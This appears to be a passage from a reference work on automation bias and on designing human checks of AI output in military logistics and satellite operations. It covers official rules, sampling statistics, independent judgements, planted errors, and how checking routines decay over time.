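Speed is a strong reason to use AI for some of this work. Lieutenant Colonel James Toomey, who plans logistics at US Northern Command, told Federal News Network that AI can assess a disruption such as a lost port in seconds, while a group with a spreadsheet would need days or weeks. A deployment plan has thousands of rows, and few people could spot every clash between them. Early warning also matters because some weapon parts take two to five years to obtain, as Roberts explains in MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). A rough forecast three years ahead may be more useful than an exact one that arrives too late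 to order the parts.

The need for AI is less obvious where the existing process works adequately. The Defense Innovation Unit (2025) reported that the military still scheduled its logistical movements by hand and that this worked "relatively well", though commercial tools were often faster and cheaper. People can also use some of the time AI saves to check its output. If software drafts a plan in one minute and a person spends ten checking it, the plan is still ready sooner than one that takes 19 minutes to write by hand.

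Toomey also argues that AI lacks human bias. Officers who have worked hard on a plan want it to win, and software can list the plan's faults without that attachment. This is an advantage, but software makes its own errors, like the fuel rate in the convoy example, and officers can become attached to its plans too. Toomey wants the tool to be simple enough for leaders who are not logisticians. That would help them follow a plan, but they are the people least likely to notice a wrong fuel rate.

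Others in the Army and in policy research are more worried, though their warnings are opinions, not measurements. In *Is Efficiency Worth Sacrificing Our Humanity?* (2025), Captain Garett Pyle, an Army logistics officer, asks whether units that depend on AI for supply could still do the job by hand if the power failed. The Berlin spacecraft experiments give this concern some support, since students whose aid did the manual work for them did not improve at it.

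Michael Hay, a civilian psychologist who works for the Army, warns in an essay for the Modern War Institute that commanders may use AI to avoid blame. A commander who trusts personal judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows the software can claim to have used the best tool available. Hay also cites NASA research in which crews using electronic checklists with automated cues talked to each other less before deciding. If supply staff did the same, the one person who knew that a track was rough might never mention it. Hay adds that nobody yet knows the full extent of automation bias in Army units under combat stress.

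Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself make it safe. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo mostly about targeting, add that people check less when software merges several steps into one recommendation. If a convoy plan showed only "feasible", the planner would not see that it assumed 0.5 litres of fuel per kilometre, the one number that needed questioning. Listing that number beside each stretch of the route would give the planner a chance to catch it.

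## How to design checks of AI output, and what official rules require

A planner can catch a wrong fuel rate only if the schedule leaves time to check it. Governments have told armed forces or companies in several documents to guard against over-reliance, but hardly any of these documents specify how much checking is enough. A team has to decide that based on its own workload and how much harm its mistakes could do.

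### Duties without quantities

The broadest commitment, though not legally binding, is the Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in February 2023. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to *What is Human in Judgment?*. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reprints the text with a commentary. Steene, a US defence official, helped to develop the Declaration. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it applies to supply forecasts. Under paragraph G, states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Paragraph I calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" throughout a system's life.

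The commentary comes closest to specifying how much checking is needed, with the principle that testing should be more rigorous when a failure would be more serious. That principle is right, but an army could claim to follow it whether it checked every output or one in a hundred. Steene and Jenks also expect that understanding a system will itself reduce automation bias. The Berlin spacecraft experiments give this only limited support, since some students followed the aid's errors despite their training.

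The United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons produced a similar duty for a much narrower class of system, weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operator stepping in. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the negotiating draft of 18 December 2025, recommends that states "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", and recommends tests that include realistic simulations. The May 2025 draft had "detect, correct or mitigate" instead. The loss of "detect" matters, even though "prevent" sounds stronger, because a state has to measure the bias to detect it but could claim to have mitigated it by issuing a warning.

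A later draft, from July 2026, asked for tests in realistic and variable conditions. It also required a weapon's targeting functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable", as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) put it in its commentary, *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Again, "adequately" sets no number. In *Box IV* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots argued that states should turn the whole section into binding requirements. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a machine transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Austria complained at the meeting that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. In November, the countries agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit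 to binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The US Department of Defense (DoD), which now calls itself the Department of War, has more detailed guidance. A DoD manual that took effect on 9 December 2024 assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational tests of AI systems (DoD, 2024). DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, lists calibrated trust among the areas where testing is critical. But according to DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the department's models and measures of how people work with autonomous systems are "not yet comprehensive or mature". Testers are therefore told to examine calibrated trust but have no agreed way to score it.

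Policy since January 2026 has instead favored speed over testing. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a new AI strategy that counts testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. A main purchasing criterion is now whether a supplier can deploy its latest model within 30 days of public release. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Delay can harm soldiers who need a tool, but a unit that receives an untested one still has to find out how often it is wrong, through its own checks or through mistakes in use.

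Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output. Awareness is a low bar, since many people in the experiments over-relied even after a clear warning. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux (2025) proposes that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on automation bias, and says more experiments are needed. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army's parts forecast falls outside it. Its list of high-risk uses does not mention satellite operations.

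One clause of Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, which recognises people at a distance, before anyone acts on it. This is a rare rule that a supervisor could audit by counting the people who verified each match. The law allows exceptions, mainly in policing.

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization, which writes common standards for European space projects, published a handbook in November 2024 on developing and verifying machine-learning software. European satellite teams can also use it for guidance. Like the organisation's other handbooks, it supports the standards without adding requirements.

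### Spending a limited number of checks

If a team receives 200 AI outputs a day and a proper check takes five minutes, checking them all would take nearly 17 staff hours. Few teams can spare two people to do only this, and those two would probably not stay attentive for long.

The rule from the start of this reference was to check an output when p × d × L is greater than c. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong (p), a check catches 80% of errors (d), and five minutes of staff time costs €5 (c). A check then pays for itself when an error would cost more than about €310. The team can sort its outputs by that loss:

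| What the output would lead to | Outputs a day | Loss if wrong | Average value of a check | Checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A step that is hard to undo, such as extending a gearbox's service interval | 12 | €50,000 | €800 | 12 |
| A costly but recoverable step, such as an urgent part order | 48 | €2,000 | €32 | 48 |
| A routine step, such as restocking filters | 140 | €100 | €1.60 | 10 at random |

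This plan takes 70 checks, or just under six hours, and avoids an average loss of about €11,150 a day. Checking all 200 outputs would avoid about €11,360, but the extra eleven hours would cost €650 and avoid €210 more in losses.

The order of work matters even more for a team with less time. With two hours a day, it could make 24 checks. Checking the 12 most serious outputs and 12 from the middle group would avoid about €9,980 a day. Spreading the same 24 checks evenly over all the outputs would avoid about €1,360.

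These figures are invented, and a team will rarely know its losses this precisely. Rough estimates are enough because the groups differ by a factor of 20 or more, so an estimate that is wrong by half would not change the plan. How people assign outputs to groups matters more. They should sort outputs by what each would cause someone to do, not by how confident or ordinary the text looks, since a wrong diagnosis can look routine.

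Random checks of the routine group can catch faults that affect many orders at once. Each check costs €5 and is worth €1.60 on average, but that average assumes that errors arise separately. If a corrupt stock table made all 140 restocking orders wrong on the same day, the loss would be €14,000, and the first random check would probably reveal it. Random checks also let the team measure its error rate instead of assuming 2%.

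These 200 outputs don't include the battery that raised no alert or the pump that the forecast left out, so the team needs separate checks for such cases. For example, someone can inspect a few parts that are not on the forecast but are due to come off the aircraft anyway.

### What 300 clean checks prove

At ten random checks a day, the team will have examined 300 routine outputs after 30 days. If it finds no errors, the team can use the formula for injected faults to be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its routine outputs are wrong. With a true error rate of 1%, 300 correct outputs in a row would happen only about one time in 20. An error rate just under 1% would still mean more than one wrong output a day among 140. One error in the 300 would raise the 1% limit to about 1.6%, and two would raise it to about 2.1%.

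The calculation assumes that the checker notices every error. If the checker catches only 80% of errors, the limit rises to about 1.25%, and at 50% it rises to 2%. The calculation also assumes that software picked the sample at random. People who choose the sample themselves tend to take outputs they can check quickly, and those may well be the ones the tool gets right.

A more serious limitation is that the result covers only the 30 days in which the team collected it. Suppose only 15 of the 300 checks fell in the weeks when a satellite passes through the Earth's shadow and relies most on its batteries. Even if those 15 checks found no errors, the error rate in those weeks could be as high as 18%. The overall figure of 1% would be correct but almost useless for judging the AI in the season that matters most. The DoD guidebook on autonomous systems warns that "black box" AI leads to unknown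 performance in untested scenarios.

Conditions also change after the sample is complete. A unit may move to a desert, a sensor may age, or a supplier may replace the model. A new model is a different tool, so the team should start counting again from zero. At ten checks a day, the team needs 30 days to collect its sample of 300. If the supplier replaced the model every month, the team would finish measuring each one at about the time the next arrived.

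Continued sampling can reveal a change in the error rate if the team looks at recent results separately. Suppose the team checks 70 outputs a week and the error rate rises from 0.5% to 5%. Two or more errors would turn up in about 5% of weeks at the old rate and about 87% at the new rate, so investigating after two errors in a week is a reasonable rule. If the team instead combined a week containing three errors with its 300 older clean checks, it would calculate an error rate of 0.8% and not investigate.

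Even with the weekly rule, about 49 routine outputs would be wrong during that first week. The team accepts this risk by not checking them all, so only outputs whose errors would cause small losses belong in the routine group.

### When two checkers miss the same error

For the most serious outputs, a team may want a second person. If each checker misses 20% of errors, two checkers together seem to miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. This is true only if their misses are unrelated. In general, if each misses a share m and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

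m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 12% of errors get past both. If the correlation is 1, the second checker catches nothing that the first missed.

Two checkers can miss the same errors even if they never talk to each other. Suppose one error in five is hard to see, and each person misses 80% of those but only 5% of the easy ones. Each person misses 20% of all errors, and the two together miss about 13% because they both fail on the same hard cases. In Skitka's flight simulator, pairs of students did no better than individuals.

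Two checkers are even more likely to make the same mistake if both see the AI's answer first. If the tool blames a stuck heater for a warm battery, both will start by looking at the heater. A second checker who can see the first one's signature has another reason to agree. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches has this weakness, since both people examine a match that the software proposed. They verify it separately but can make the same mistake if the wrong person looks very similar.

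A second program that uses the same data may share the first one's errors. A second check is most useful when it could give a different result if the first were wrong. Examples are a reading from another sensor, a call to the hangar, or a diagnosis from someone who has seen the telemetry but not the tool's explanation.

### Getting a judgement before the AI's answer

The simplest way to protect that independence is to have people write down their own view before they see the AI's output. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) reviews evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear power and concludes that experts who work with highly accurate systems verify less, think of fewer explanations and become less likely to notice when the automation fails. Reviewers who routinely see the AI's output first find this change hard to notice in themselves because it happens gradually.

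Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models the effect for engineers who search a design for hazards. If a person finds a share h of the hazards and the AI finds a share a, and they work independently, together they find

1 − (1 − h) × (1 − a)

A person who finds 60% and an AI that finds 50% would together find 80%.

Seeing the AI's list first weakens a reviewer's own search for hazards in several ways. The list suggests which kinds of hazard to consider. Reviewers also spend most of their time verifying the listed hazards, which is a bounded task with visible progress, and little time searching for missing ones. Siddique estimates that verification takes 60% to 70% of their effort. A reviewer who thinks of a hazard that the AI left out may also doubt it and drop it.

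In the model these effects multiply. If each of the three left the reviewer only 80% as effective, the share of hazards the person finds would fall from 60% to about 31%, and the person and the AI together would find 65%. If the AI found only 30%, together they would find about 52%, fewer than the person would have found alone. These percentages are invented, and Siddique's own parameters are estimates, so the model cannot predict how large a team's loss will be. But it shows that adding a tool can make the final result worse even when every item on the tool's list is correct.

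Siddique describes two other arrangements that avoid most of the problem. The engineer can finish an analysis alone and then ask the AI what is missing, or do all the reasoning and leave formatting and cross-references to the AI. The first would suit a supply officer drafting a convoy plan, and would probably have preserved the officer's knowledge that part of the route was a rough track.

Experiments with people give this approach moderate support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing", designs that interrupt the habit of accepting an answer. The 199 participants changed the ingredients of meals to reduce their carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation.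 Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more from the designs than people who don't.

Those ratings are a practical problem because staff can often get around a screen they dislike. A team that judged new software by a satisfaction survey might also remove its most effective safeguard.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that giving people longer to decide reduced the influence of the AI's answer. When the researchers gave more time to cases in which the AI was less confident, and explained why, people did better on cases where the AI was both unsure and wrong. This works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The method would give the least time to confident errors, so a team should still sort cases by stakes first.

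An AI can still influence people who write down their own view before seeing its output. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment had made every estimate alone two weeks earlier, and still moved towards the AI's estimates when those were wrong. But writing down a view first does leave a record of any disagreement, and software can hold an order until someone explains a wide gap between the person's view and the AI's.

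Forming an independent view also takes time. At ten minutes per output, it would add two hours a day for the team's 12 most serious outputs. For the 140 routine ones it would add more than 23 hours, far more time than avoiding their errors is worth. A forced 30-second pause would add 100 minutes a day if applied to all 200 outputs, or six minutes if applied only to the top 12.

### Questions and accountability

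A pause gives people time to think but does not make them do so. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two tools that demand more effort: a "reflection machine", which questions a person about the reasons for a decision, and a tool that presents "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the output. An engineer about to accept the stuck-heater diagnosis might have to say what the heater current would be if the sensor were loose instead. Such a question probably stays effective longer than a pause because the answer changes from case to case, but a poor question wastes time whenever the output is sound.

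The evidence that accountability reduces errors is mixed. Telling airline pilots that they would have to answer for their performance had no significant effect on their errors, but in *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students who had to account for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. What people have to answer for seems to matter. A supply officer whose commander counts cleared requests has a reason to approve forecasts quickly. Having to defend the accuracy of ten decisions chosen at random would give the officer a reason to look at the evidence.

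The UN draft of December 2025 also relies on accountability, and states that people cannot transfer it to machines. Accountability may help when people have the means to check a system's output, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked those means.

### Planted errors

If 2% of AI outputs are wrong, 98 checks in 100 find no error, and people are poor at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

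Airports face an extreme version of this problem, because almost no bags contain a bomb. Their X-ray machines can use software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag. After the officer flags or clears the bag, the screen reveals that the weapon was artificial. This gives officers practice and feedback, and it lets supervisors measure a detection rate, which they couldn't do with real bombs because those are too rare.

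A satellite or supply team could plant two wrong outputs a day among the 60 that it always checks, which would take ten minutes. If the checkers caught 54 of the 60 errors planted over 30 days, their detection rate would be 90%, with a plausible range of roughly 80% to 96%. Most teams can otherwise only guess this rate, which is the d in the rule for when a check is worth doing. Teams can also use it to correct the error rate found in the random sample. If checkers catch 80% of errors and find an error rate of 0.8%, the true rate is about 1%.

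The meaning of the figure depends on the quality of the planted errors. A battery reading of 300 degrees would test almost nothing because it is obviously wrong. The best source is the tool's own past mistakes, including diagnoses in which every reading and citation is correct and only the cause is wrong. A team should also delete some items from the output, such as a forecast's entry for a pump that the team knows is worn. The Berlin experiments suggest that practice with wrong outputs alone would probably not make people look for missing ones.

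Planting errors also has risks of its own:

- A planted order could reach a warehouse, or a planted command a satellite. The software has to hold each one and reveal it as soon as the checker accepts or rejects it.
- With a real error rate of 2%, the 60 checked outputs contain about 1.2 real errors a day, so more than half of the errors that checkers see would be artificial. They may start to dismiss a real one as a test.
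- Staff may feel that managers are trying to trick them. A team that punishes people for missing planted errors can expect them to warn each other about the day's plants, and its detection rate will then be worthless.

Planting errors also restores attention only partly. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people still missed 16% of the tools when one image in ten contained one. Two planted errors a day would raise the share of faulty outputs among the team's full checks from 2% to about 5%.

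### Checks that become routine

Any check that people repeat hundreds of times can turn into a formality. Kahn and colleagues describe how this happened with drivers. The driver in the 2016 Autopilot crash had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. After a federal investigation, Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software. The update made the alerts more prominent, added checks when the driver switched the system on, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could ignore some of the new safety features, and the instructions were easy to skip. Regulators opened a new investigation of the update in April 2024.

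Managers can also weaken a check. Siddique expects that once they see an AI draft an analysis in minutes, they will allow less time for human work, and that this will worsen all the other effects. A hurried reviewer relies more on the AI's list and leaves out more of the hazards that are not on it. The US strategy adds to the pressure with monthly reports on how fast its priority projects deploy and operate. A team can protect its checks by setting the time for them when it adopts the tool, and by reporting what they find alongside any figures on speed.

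For the team in the example, all the measures together would take about eight hours a day: just under six for the 70 checks, two for independent views on the most serious outputs, and ten minutes for planted errors. That is less than half the time it would take to check every output. It is better to share the work among several people, since one person doing all of it would soon start approving outputs without properly checking them.

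The records of the checks show when people have stopped checking carefully. Warning signs include a five-minute check that now takes 40 seconds, or a month in which nobody changed an output even though the random sample was finding errors. Time alone can mislead, because the Berlin students who missed a wrong diagnosis had often opened every reading they needed. A falling detection rate for planted errors is better evidence. When it falls, the team should first try changing who does the checks and how many each person does in a row, because a bored checker can tick an extra box without checking more carefully.
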